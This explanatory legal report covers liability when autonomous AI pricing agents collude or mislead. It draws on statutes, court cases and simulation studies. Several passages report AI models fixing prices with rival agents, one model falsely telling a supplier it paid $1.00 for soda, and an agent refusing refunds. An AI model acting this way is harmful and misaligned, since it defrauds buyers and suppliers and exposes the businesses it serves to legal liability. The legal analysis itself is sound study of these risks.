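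The owner's state of mind would still affect the penalty. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent. An owner who neither knew nor suspected that an agent was fixing prices would be unlikely to go to prison, even if buyers could recover their money in a civil case. In *The robots are coming*, McCormick and White (2026) suggest that legal responsibility could arise where a person tells an agent to deal autonomously with other agents and lets it control prices. They add that this depends largely on how aware the person was of what the agent was doing.

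### What California and New York have added

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, adds rules on shared pricing software to the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price (quoted by the law firm Pillsbury). The law makes no exception for software that uses only public data, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

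Two shops' agents that run on the same model and read each other's posted prices might therefore fall within the definition, but that alone would not make them illegal. AB 325 bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) describes this ban as essentially a restatement of existing law. AB 325 also bans coercing someone into adopting a recommended price, which is new because it does not require an agreement. The law does not define coercion, but Alston & Bird reads the legislative materials as covering penalties for firms that decline a recommendation. A vendor that charged the water shops extra for refusing a recommended price of $2.50 might therefore break the law.

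AB 325 may help buyers most by lowering what they have to allege at the start of a lawsuit. A complaint need only contain facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action" (text reproduced in California Energy Commission, 2026). This rule applies to conspiracy claims under the Cartwright Act generally, including those that involve no algorithm. In US lawsuits, claimants usually get the other side's internal records only after their complaint survives a request to dismiss it. Buyers of water could not read the agents' emails before then, and under a higher threshold they might never see them.

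New York's law is narrower, covering only residential rents, but goes further. Section 340-b of the General Business Law has been in force since 15 December 2025. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) explains that it bars owners and managers from using algorithmic programs to set rents, and bars others from licensing software that coordinates them. For landlords who use such software, the law removes the need to prove that they agreed with one another, which is the hardest part of a normal antitrust case.

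RealPage sued to block the law, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the law prohibits lawful advice. A federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction after finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed on its claim that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York's attorney general has asked the court to withdraw the order, which covers only part of the law.

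This ruling is provisional, but it suggests that states may struggle to ban software that recommends prices. An agent that changes prices directly, without recommending them to a person, looks less like a speaker giving advice, so states might find autonomous agents easier to regulate than the earlier, simpler software.

### No known case over an autonomous agent

None of the cases above began with software that decided on its own to coordinate. Topkins made his own agreement, and people at Eturas, RealPage and Cendyn designed or sold the systems in dispute. McCormick and White, two British barristers writing in March 2026, discuss how the law might treat a cartel of autonomous agents but name no enforcement case. Their example is a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent urged the others to form cartels. People can ask their agents to write such posts, and no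 one paid a higher price because of this one, so a regulator would have little to act on.

Agents that negotiate by email, with no person involved, do not fit neatly into any of the CMA's three categories of algorithmic collusion. The categories, from a 2021 CMA paper quoted by McCormick and White, are software that supports an agreement between firms, software that firms share, and software that learns to collude without exchanging information. The CMA nonetheless promises in its draft plan for 2026–27 to scan markets for unlawful activity and to act where it sees evidence of collusion.

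### Whether to outlaw tacit collusion by algorithms

In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, made the case for applying existing law to algorithms. As Steptoe quotes her, if it isn't OK for "a guy named Bob" to do something, it probably isn't OK for an algorithm either. Bob may not email a competitor to agree on a price, and he takes a serious risk if he collects private sales data from two competing shops and advises both. He may, however, look at a rival's price and match it. This test is easy to apply and requires no new theory of how software makes decisions. Illegal agreements between agents may also be easier to detect, because agents negotiate in writing, whereas a person might use the telephone.

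The law could tolerate tacit collusion partly because people who cannot talk to each other find it hard to settle on a high price and keep to it. Language models often do both in simulations. If they do the same in real markets, a rule that applies only when competitors exchange messages would miss much of the harm, and the buyers harmed would have nobody to sue.

Scholars disagreed about what counts as an agreement long before pricing software existed. In 1962 the Harvard law professor Donald Turner argued that courts should not punish sellers for considering their rivals' likely responses, because no judge could sensibly order a business to ignore them. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high in this way have in effect accepted each other's offers, and that the law could treat this as an agreement.

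The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that Turner's objection does not apply to pricing algorithms. A judge cannot inspect or rewrite a manager's thoughts, but experts can test a pricing program by feeding it different prices, and a court can order its owner to change it. Harrington proposed banning programs that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting its price. Companies could run the same tests before using a program, so they would have some warning of what was illegal.

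Opponents reply that wider rules would also catch ordinary price-matching. Bea makes the related point in *Gibson* that a business does not have to ignore information just because its competitors have it too. A shop that risked a fine whenever its prices tracked a neighbour's might stop responding to price cuts, and buyers would lose the benefit. A ban on prices above the competitive level would avoid this problem, but a court would have to estimate that level and a shop owner would have to guess it in advance. Researchers know the competitive price in their simulations because they wrote the demand formula.

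The experiments strengthen this objection, perhaps more than its supporters realise. Suppose a regulator tests agents by showing them a rival's price cut of 10 cents. A shop that honestly promises to match any lower price would also cut its price by 10 cents, which looks like swift retaliation. The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high but barely responded to such cuts. A simple test for retaliation would therefore flag the honest shop but not the agents that overcharge. A better test might also examine how agents respond to price rises and how prices change over many rounds, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even these patterns are hard to interpret.

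A narrower rule may be possible in the United States, where the FTC can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement. But in a 1984 case about petrol additives, a federal appeals court required some evidence of an anticompetitive purpose, or of the lack of an independent business reason, before the agency could condemn such conduct. An agent's instructions and notes could sometimes provide that evidence, for example if its owner told it to discourage a rival from cutting prices. An instruction simply to maximise profit would probably not be enough, even though that instruction alone often led to such conduct in the experiments.

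## Liability of the business that deploys the agent

The emails between the two water shops' agents prove an illegal agreement between the shops only if the law treats what the agents wrote as the owners' acts. It probably does. Companies are already liable for what their employees do, and regulators in Europe and the United States take the same view of software. A deployer would therefore probably have to pay for its agent's price-fixing even if nobody at the business knew. A criminal conviction is much less likely, because prosecutors usually have to prove what some person knew or intended. Customers who lose money because of an agent's false statement are in a stronger position, and one has already won a case over a chatbot.

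### How companies answer for people

A company can act only through others, so the law needs rules about whose acts count as the company's. EU competition law has a strict rule for employees. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability for anti-competitive behaviour by your employees and outside contractors* explains that an employee's anti-competitive conduct counts as the employer's even if senior managers knew nothing about it. An employer cannot avoid liability by blaming a "rogue employee", and the European Commission has refused to accept that staff disobeyed instructions as a reason even to reduce a fine.

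US law reaches much the same result through the doctrine of respondeat superior, under which an employer is liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the employer's benefit. The employer can be liable even if the employee disobeyed instructions, as a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels shows. Hotels and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions, and the hotels agreed to favour suppliers that contributed money. Hilton's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that had not paid, although his managers had told him to stay out of the boycott. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's criminal conviction, reasoning that businesses should be responsible for the people they delegate to because this gives owners a strong reason to make sure the law is followed.

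Companies are less likely to be held liable for the actions of independent contractors, who run their own businesses, than for those of employees. If a shop's plumber fixes prices with other plumbers, the shop would not be fined.

### Why software fits these rules imperfectly

An AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor. *Law-Following AI*, an article on designing agents to obey the law, points out that legal systems address their commands to human beings, so an animal can act but cannot break the law. Software cannot break the law either. This makes respondeat superior hard to apply, because the doctrine normally holds an employer liable for a wrong that an employee has committed.

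Courts can avoid the difficulty by treating the agent as a tool. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law, an influential summary of US case law, takes this approach. It states that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and that a program's user bears the consequences of a malfunction even if nobody anticipated it. On this view, the email proposing $2.50 is the shop's own email, so a court does not have to attribute anyone else's act to the shop.

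The comparison with a tool is weak too, because a person who uses a calculator decides what to calculate, whereas the owner of the water shop never decided to write to the rival. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm FKKS, which expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. The answer depends on how broadly a court describes that conduct. The owner authorised the agent to set prices and send emails, but not to fix prices. Courts use the broad description for employees, as in the Hilton case, and it is hard to see why a business should be better off because it delegated the same job to software.

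Whether a court compares the agent to an employee or to a tool may therefore matter little in a civil claim. It matters more in a criminal case, because a court can attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but a tool has no intent to attribute.

Under the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, a firm involved in illegal pricing cannot excuse itself on the ground that an algorithm set the price. The Guidelines compare the algorithm to an employee, or to an outside consultant working under the firm's "direction or control", and conclude that the firm remains in control of it.

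This passage concerns firms that are already involved in illegal pricing, so it settles who is liable but not whether an illegal agreement exists. The guidelines also do not bind the EU's courts. The claim that the firm remains in control is easier to accept for a program that always stays one cent below the cheapest rival than for an agent that nobody has checked for months. But the agent's owner can still rewrite its instructions, take away its email account or switch it off, which is more control than most employers have over a sales clerk.

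The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) compared AI agents to employees in guidance on consumer law, not competition law. The law firm Bristows extends the comparison to price coordination, and another firm, Pinsent Masons, thinks businesses may also be responsible for their agents under competition law.

### When an outside contractor runs the agent

The leading EU case on contractors is *VM Remonts*, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2016. Three Latvian companies bid to supply food to schools. One hired a legal adviser to prepare its bid, and the adviser passed the work to a subcontractor. Without telling the company, the subcontractor used that bid to write the other two companies' bids. According to Noerr's *European Court of Justice rules on liability for independent service providers* (2016), Latvia's competition authority found that all three had broken the law. Latvia's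 Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the first company was liable for something it had neither authorised nor known about.

The Court of Justice answered that a contractor who sells services independently is a separate business, so its acts do not automatically count as the client's. The client is liable if any one of these conditions is met:

- The contractor was in fact working under the client's direction or control.
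- The client knew of the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen their anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

A shop that runs its own agent probably cannot use this more lenient rule. The court based the rule on the fact that the contractor sells services on a market for payment, which software does not do. In *Voestalpine* (2015), the EU's General Court attributed even a human sales agent's cartel meetings to the steelmaker he represented, because it treated the two as one economic unit. A shop and its software are much more clearly a single unit, because the shop bears every gain and loss.

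*VM Remonts* matters more if the shop pays a contractor to configure and run the agent, or buys pricing as a service from a vendor. The shop's liability may then depend on what it could have foreseen.

Lawyers disagree about how demanding the foreseeability condition is. Wolters Kluwer thinks the threshold could be low, almost a presumption that the client is liable unless it can show otherwise. The court had rejected an explicit presumption of that kind, which its adviser, Advocate General Melchior Wathelet, had proposed. Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, argues that the condition can never sensibly apply. The court adapted it from an earlier case about a company that had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the other members were likely to do. A client that has seen nothing of its contractor's dealings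 could only speculate about what the contractor would do.

Published tests of AI models weaken this objection considerably. A company can read how readily Claude Opus 5 joined cartels in the Arena, whereas it has no way to look up how often its lawyer's subcontractor rigs bids. The CMA has also warned publicly that advanced AI systems told to maximise profit may learn to coordinate, even if no human intends to collude.

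Suppose a water shop's contractor runs its agent on Opus 5, gives it an email account and tells it only to maximise profit. A court could well find that the shop should have foreseen the risk of collusion. The shop would have a better argument if the contractor had chosen Opus 5.5, which did not collude in the simulation. The shop could also argue that an agent's conduct in a simulation is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real shop. A court might expect a supermarket chain to know this research and be more forgiving towards the owner of a kiosk.

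Even then, the shop must also have been "prepared to accept the risk". A shop that read the test results and did nothing seems to have accepted it, but one that had the contractor block emails to competitors, and checked that the block worked, can reasonably argue that it did not.

Foreseeability may matter in practice even for shops that run their own agents. Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to focus on whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's collusion. *VM Remonts* is also relevant in the UK, where courts still generally follow EU competition rulings from before 2021, although they can depart from them.

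### What California's AB 316 changes

Under a California statute, AB 316, a business sued over harm from its AI cannot argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

Defendants can still raise every other defence. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), specifically mentions evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A water shop could argue that it charged $2.50 because its wholesale costs had gone up, or that the vendor was partly to blame.

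AB 316 also does not create a new right to sue. It limits the defenses a defendant can raise in an existing lawsuit, but it creates no duty and sets no damages. Buyers of water would still need a claim under another law, such as California's Cartwright Act. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites the state's general negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. That rule would probably help the buyers less, because California courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

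It is less clear whether AB 316 stops the shop from arguing that there was no agreement because no person agreed to anything. Claimants have to prove an agreement, and disputing their proof is not the same as raising a defence. But if the shop's whole argument is that the agent acted alone, it comes very close to what AB 316 forbids. The answer could decide a case under the Cartwright Act, but it would not affect a claim under the federal Sherman Act, since a state cannot change the defences to a federal claim.

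The law's wording seems to deny the defence to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. This seems to answer Srinivasan's criticism that the law does not specify which company loses the defence when several companies' agents interact. However, the law lacks a rule for dividing liability among those companies.

### Why a criminal case is harder

Buyers who sue a water shop for damages do not have to show that its owner meant to break the law. If they prove price-fixing in a US court, the court triples their damages, so a $40,000 overcharge leads to a $120,000 award. The European Commission and the CMA can fine a company that broke competition law either intentionally or negligently.

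A US criminal case requires proof of intent. In the UK, an individual commits the cartel offence, which carries up to five years in prison, only by agreeing with at least one other person to make or carry out a prohibited arrangement. Neither rule fits a case in which two programs made the agreement without their owners' knowledge.

Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a struggling hospital that tells its agent to maximise receipts and obey the law. The agent starts entering false billing codes that inflate what the government pays. This is fraud, but nobody at the hospital committed it "knowingly and willfully", as the statute requires. At worst, the staff were negligent in not noticing. Courts generally will not convict individuals for someone else's crime without some personal blame. A company's guilt depends on the intent of specific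 employees, so the Hilton case would not help a prosecutor much. Hilton's purchasing agent knew he was threatening a supplier, but no employee of the water shops knew about the emails.

When the Justice Department sued RealPage, it said that "training a machine to break the law is still breaking the law" (quoted by Steptoe). This may be true of someone who sets out to build a price-fixing program, but an owner who only asked for profit has not set out to build one.

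Scholars disagree about whether a court could instead attribute the agent's own intent to the business. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, deny that current AI systems have intentions in the way people do. They worry that laws based on intent might give immunity to those who use AI. According to Mondaq, they prefer objective standards such as negligence or strict liability. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, impute it to companies and sometimes treat it as a fiction, so on this view they could do the same with an AI system.

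Mondaq objects that a court could not establish an AI system's intent because the system's decision-making is mostly opaque. The experiments weaken this objection but do not remove it. Claude Fable 5's written admission of collusion was plainer than most of what human cartel members put in writing. But Lee and Park's results suggest that such notes can be a poor guide to conduct, so a court would need to be careful with them.

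Gervais and Nay's approach is most convincing for deciding who should pay for a loss. Imprisoning a shop owner for an intent that exists only in a program's logs is much harder to defend. The case for a criminal fine on the company is more evenly balanced, since courts already attribute individuals' intent to companies.

### Wilful blindness and recklessness

US courts treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to deliberately avoid learning it. A water shop's owner would probably meet this test if they saw weekly profit jump from $100 to $500, suspected a deal with the other shop, and told the contractor to stop saving the agent's emails. An owner who is pleased with the money and never wonders where it came from has been careless,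 but has not deliberately avoided learning anything.

Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. A recklessness standard would cover more owners, including one who read the Arena results and chose Opus 5 anyway. However, the Supreme Court distinguished recklessness from wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*, and a price-fixing conspiracy requires someone to join it knowingly. Recklessness is therefore probably not enough to make an owner liable for such a conspiracy under present US law.

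Mondaq suggests that legislatures could lower the standard for some crimes to negligence, or extend a doctrine under which officers of food and drug companies can be guilty of minor offences they knew nothing about.

The UK already has a similar civil penalty. A court can disqualify a director for up to 15 years if the company broke competition law, the director ought to have known about it, and the court considers the director unfit to manage a company. Disqualification is a greater risk than prison for an owner who trades through a company and does not read the agent's emails.

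### Customers the agent misleads

Customers can often win without proving intent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and the airline refused the refund. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

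Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He saw the chatbot as just part of the airline's website, and said it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. Because negligence is required, a business that tested its agent thoroughly might avoid liability. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. As a small-claims tribunal decision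 from British Columbia, his ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning is straightforward and other courts may well find it persuasive.

Consumer protection law can be stricter still. In a 2013 case, an Austrian travel agency advertised hotels as available only through it. The hotels had promised this exclusivity but broke the promise. The EU's Court of Justice held that the advertising could be an unfair commercial practice even if the agency had taken all the care required of it. A shop whose agent misstates a price might therefore gain little by showing that it chose a good model.

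Customers often have a legal right to a refund. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 entitles buyers of faulty goods to a remedy whether or not the shop has promised one, so a real customer with an expired Snickers bar, like the one in Andon Labs' simulation, could rely on it. In its guidance on AI agents, the CMA tells businesses to have someone with suitable experience regularly review how the agent handles refund requests, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possible orders to compensate consumers. Few people will sue over a small refund, so a shop whose agent refuses hundreds of them probably faces a greater threat from the regulator than from lawsuits.

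Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* in October 2026 that the US FTC similarly considers companies liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do. Under the FTC's 1984 policy on deception, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them, even if the business did not intend to deceive.

In July 2026 the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI and accuracy, aimed at AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed objectives (Holland & Knight, 2026). Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* reports that technical errors and hallucinations would not automatically break the law. It would be risky for a shop to rely on this, because the statement is a draft about companies that market AI systems, and a customer who receives false information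 about refunds is misled whatever the technical cause. Sayyed (2026), commenting on the draft, agrees with the FTC that AI products and services are not exempt from the ban on deception. The recent FTC cases that Sayyed cites concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, not false statements by an agent.

### Suppliers the agent lies to

Suppliers are businesses, so consumer law generally does not protect them, but they can sue for misrepresentation. When Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to be paying $1.00 for soda that cost it $1.35, it made a false statement of fact, whereas "I won't pay more than a dollar" would have been ordinary bargaining.

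Courts have dealt with this kind of lie between people. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had pushed up the rent by inventing a higher offer from someone else. But to prove fraud, a claimant usually has to show that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, which raises the problem of intent again.

Suppliers can claim damages more easily under English law. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business that made a false statement to win a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. The shop could hardly prove this, because its own records would show that it was paying $1.35. The supplier would still have to prove its loss, which is not necessarily 35 cents a can, because without the lie it might have sold at a price in between, or not at all.

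### How the shops' defences would hold up

If buyers or a regulator brought a case over the $2.50 agreement, the owners would probably first argue that they never told their agents to fix prices. This is true, and it is a good defence to a criminal charge, but it is weak against a civil claim or a fine because employers are liable even for employees who disobey a direct order. An owner who wrote only "maximise profit" is in a weaker position than Hilton, whose managers had told their purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott.

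The owners might also say they knew nothing about the emails. In a civil case, this helps mainly if an outside contractor ran the agent, and then only if the shop could not have foreseen the collusion or did not accept the risk. The defence no longer applies once an owner finds out. Wolters Kluwer explains that a company in this position has to distance itself publicly, so that the other participants understand it is withdrawing, and should consider reporting the conduct in return for immunity from fines. An owner who reads the emails and leaves the price at $2.50 has knowingly joined the agreement and could also face criminal charges.

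How much a compliance programme helps a business depends on the jurisdiction. Prompers and colleagues write that an effective programme may help show that a company could not have predicted or prevented the collusion, but that it will not reduce a fine under EU or UK practice. In the United States, the Justice Department considers a company's programme when deciding whether to bring criminal charges. Under its guidance since 2024, this includes how the company manages the risks of AI and pricing software. A programme can also count against the business. For example, a memo warning that the agent might collude, followed by no action, is good evidence that the business foresaw and accepted the risk.

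The argument that nobody can predict what a language model will do is probably the weakest of the four, though it may sound the most reasonable. In California, AB 316 rules out its simplest form, that the AI acted alone. Elsewhere, an owner who calls the model unpredictable comes close to admitting that they knew it was risky to give it control of the shop's prices and an email account. The argument is stronger if the owner can point to something specific, such as a model that had refused to collude in every published test but began colluding after an update the developer did not announce. Such evidence might support a claim against the developer, but the shop would probably still have to pay the buyers.

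## Liability of developers, vendors, operators and marketplaces

A small shop may not have $120,000, so the buyers of water have a reason to look for richer defendants among the companies that built, ran or hosted the agents. Those companies are generally liable for a cartel only if they knowingly helped it. A vendor that pools competitors' private data runs the greatest risk, and the developer of a general-purpose model probably runs the least. Negligence and product liability claims would probably fail, because an overcharge is a purely financial loss. But if a US court finds that a company joined the cartel, that company can be made to pay all of the tripled damages, with no right to make the others contribute.

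All of this assumes that the two agents agreed on $2.50. If they reached that price by tacit collusion, there is no cartel for the outside companies to have helped, and those companies are as safe from liability as the shops.

### Vendors at the centre of a cartel

In a hub-and-spoke case, the vendor is the hub and its contracts with competing customers are the spokes. To prove a cartel, a claimant has to show both the contracts and a "rim", which is an agreement among the competitors. A U.S. Department of Justice paper traces the wheel metaphor to *Kotteakos* (1946), a loan fraud case in which many borrowers had dealt with the same broker. The Supreme Court found several conspiracies instead of one, because nothing connected the borrowers to each other.

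The claimant must then show that the hub knew about the competitors' agreement, took part in it and facilitated it, as JD Supra's *Second Circuit affirms district court* explains in its account of the Apple e-books case. In 2010, Apple wanted to sell e-books without having to match Amazon's price of $9.99. It signed similar contracts with five large publishers, and the prices of many bestsellers rose to $12.99 or $14.99. Apple argued that it was a retailer and did not compete with the publishers. In the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the appeals court rejected the idea that the organiser of a price-fixing conspiracy can escape the per se rule because it operates at a different level of the market.

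Apple negotiated with each publisher, whereas a software vendor may never discuss its customers' rivals with them. Courts are still deciding what evidence can prove the rim in such a case. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived a lawsuit by guests against a group of Atlantic City casino hotels and Cendyn, the vendor in *Gibson*. According to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing antitrust claims against casino hotels* (2026), the guests allege that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their current private prices and occupancy, and accepted 90% of the rates it recommended. Room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. The court thought this odd unless each hotel expected the others to keep their rates up too, because a casino also loses gambling revenue when a room is empty.

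The hotels could override any recommendation, but the Third Circuit did not consider this decisive. It also did not expect the guests to explain how the software worked before they had access to Cendyn's records. *Third Circuit reinstates algorithmic price fixing claims against casino hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes the ruling as arguably in conflict with *Gibson*. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because the guests in *Gibson* had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim and never alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

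The Third Circuit decided only that the case can continue. According to Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026), the court did not rule on how the software works, and it accepted that competitors may use the same program "separately and independently". A vendor can still win once the evidence is in, as happened in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, where renters accused another maker of rental software of pooling landlords' data. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* reports that a California state court ruled for the defendants without a trial because the program did not combine competitors' private data to suggest prices. The renters had argued as a fallback that adopting the same algorithm was enough, but the court required an agreement among the landlords themselves, according to Today's General Counsel's *New Ruling Clarifies Algorithmic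 Price-Fixing Antitrust Risk*.

Suppose one vendor sold agents to both water shops and kept their data apart, but the agents then emailed each other and settled on a price of $2.50. The emails supply the rim, but buyers would struggle to show that the vendor knew about them. Their case would be much stronger if the vendor had noticed the emails while fixing a fault and done nothing, or had advertised that shops using its agents avoid price wars with each other.

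### When a marketplace becomes a hub

A marketplace is a site where competing shops sell, and it usually takes a percentage of each sale. It can gain from a cartel without doing anything. At a 10% commission, it would earn $250 a week from the two water shops if they charged $2.50 a bottle, compared with $170 at $1.70. This gives the marketplace a motive, but a claimant still has to prove the same things against it as against a vendor. Showing both shops' prices on one page does not prove anything, since buyers need to compare them.

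The risk is much higher for a marketplace that intervenes in prices, as Eturas did by capping travel agencies' discounts. A marketplace that runs the pricing software faces a similar problem. In 2016 a federal judge in New York allowed a passenger to pursue a claim that Uber's drivers had in effect agreed with one another on fares by accepting the app's pricing algorithm, and that the company's chief executive had organised the agreement. The dispute went to arbitration, which Uber won in 2020, so no court decided whether the claim was right. A marketplace that offers pricing agents to its sellers would face similar arguments, especially if the agents used private sales data from the whole site.

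### The consultancy that helped run a cartel

The leading EU case on firms that help a cartel from outside is the Court of Justice's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). AC-Treuhand was a Zurich consultancy that worked for producers of heat stabilisers, additives used in plastics. From 1993 to 2000 the producers fixed prices and divided up customers in two related cartels. The consultancy organised and attended their meetings, collected and supplied sales data, offered to mediate when the producers fell out, and encouraged them to compromise. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel.

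AC-Treuhand argued that it could not have restricted competition in a market where it sold nothing. The court replied that nothing in the ban limits it to companies active in the affected market. Otherwise, a company could actively support a cartel and escape liability simply because it did business elsewhere.

The Commission must prove that such a helper intended to contribute, by its own conduct, to the cartel members' shared aims. It must also prove that the helper knew what the members were planning or doing, or could have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand clearly met both conditions, since the purpose of its contracts was to help the cartels.

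Noerr's *Landmark ruling establishing liability of cartel facilitator* notes that the judgment left open how far a company is at risk if it helps a cartel unknowingly. The EU's General Court partly answered this question in 2017, when it annulled part of a decision against ICAP, a broker accused of helping bank traders manipulate interest-rate benchmarks. The court found that the Commission had not proved that ICAP knew, or should have known, of one bank's role in one of the schemes. Providing a service that happens to be useful to a cartel does not seem to be enough to make a company liable.

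### Operators who run rivals' agents

Operators are more likely than vendors or developers to know what the agents are doing, because they configure the agents and may read their logs. If the operator is an employee of the shop, the shop is liable for what the employee does. A contractor can be liable in its own right, and the risk is greatest when it works for competing shops.

It is not unlawful in itself for one contractor to run both water shops' agents, just as it is not unlawful to do both shops' accounts. The contractor can keep the two sets of records apart and give each agent separate instructions. It risks liability if it uses one shop's plans to set the other's prices, as the subcontractor in *VM Remonts* did when it wrote three competing bids. That case dealt with the client's liability. The closest authority on the contractor's own liability is the *AC-Treuhand* test, though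 no court appears to have applied it to someone who runs AI agents.

The contractor might instead do nothing wrong at first, then open the logs and find that the agents have agreed on $2.50. The Court of Justice repeated in *AC-Treuhand* that a company that sits through a cartel meeting without clearly objecting can be liable, because its silence encourages the others. A contractor that learns of the agreement and leaves both agents running does more than stay silent, because its paid work keeps the agreement going. In the United States, its staff could also face criminal charges because, unlike the shop owners, they would know about the agreement.

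The case is harder if a contractor sets both agents to $2.50 without telling either owner. The contractor has plainly coordinated the prices, but the shops may not have agreed to anything. A US conspiracy needs at least two participants, so buyers would have to show that one of the owners knew. Without that proof, the FTC might still treat the contractor's conduct as an unfair method of competition. In the EU, a shop's liability would depend on whether it could have foreseen the arrangement and accepted the risk. If neither shop could have, it is unclear whether there was a cartel for the contractor to join.

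### Whether test results amount to knowledge

A developer is usually further from the cartel. It sells a huge number of businesses access to the same model, and many of them compete with one another. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) explains that a standard language model runs on fixed parameters, so it does not pass one customer's information to another in real time. It differs in this from the rental software that pooled landlords' data.

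The best argument for holding a developer liable is that it knew the model tended to collude. Anthropic, for example, could read Andon Labs' report of Claude Opus 5's cartels in the Arena. No court seems to have decided whether such a report gives a developer the knowledge needed to make it a participant in a customer's cartel.

In the EU, the results would help a claimant meet half of the *AC-Treuhand* test, because they make collusion foreseeable, and a developer that keeps selling the model unchanged has arguably accepted the risk. But the claimant must also show that the developer intended to contribute to the cartel's aims. A developer that charges the same fee whether its customers compete or collude has no obvious reason to want them to collude.

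DLA Piper takes a stricter view, suggesting that a developer could be liable if it "should reasonably be aware" of such use. Its signs of awareness include ignored complaints and internal documents about a known risk that the developer did not address. This seems to go further than *AC-Treuhand*, where the consultancy knew exactly what it was helping with. If DLA Piper is right, the records that regulation encourages developers to keep could be used against them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already prompts developers to document whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems.

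US courts have drawn a similar line between knowing that customers may break the law and joining them. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that suppliers of sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy, because nobody had proved that they knew of it. Three years later, in *Direct Sales*, it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need and encouraged the orders with discounts. The wholesaler knew from the size of the orders what this particular customer was doing.

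A simulation result is closer to the sugar case than to the morphine case. From it, Anthropic can learn that some customers' agents may fix prices, but not that these two shops' agents have done so. Anthropic's position would be closer to the morphine case if a buyer or regulator sent it the emails and it kept serving both shops without asking questions.

### Negligence in design or warning

A claimant suing a developer in negligence has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. The claimant does not have to prove that the developer knew about the cartel.

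Buyers might find carelessness easier to prove than some other parts of a claim against the developer. They could argue that a safer design was possible, because Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude. They could also argue that the developer should have warned its customers. But a clear warning would mainly protect the developer. A shop that received one and still gave the agent an email account would find it very hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the collusion.

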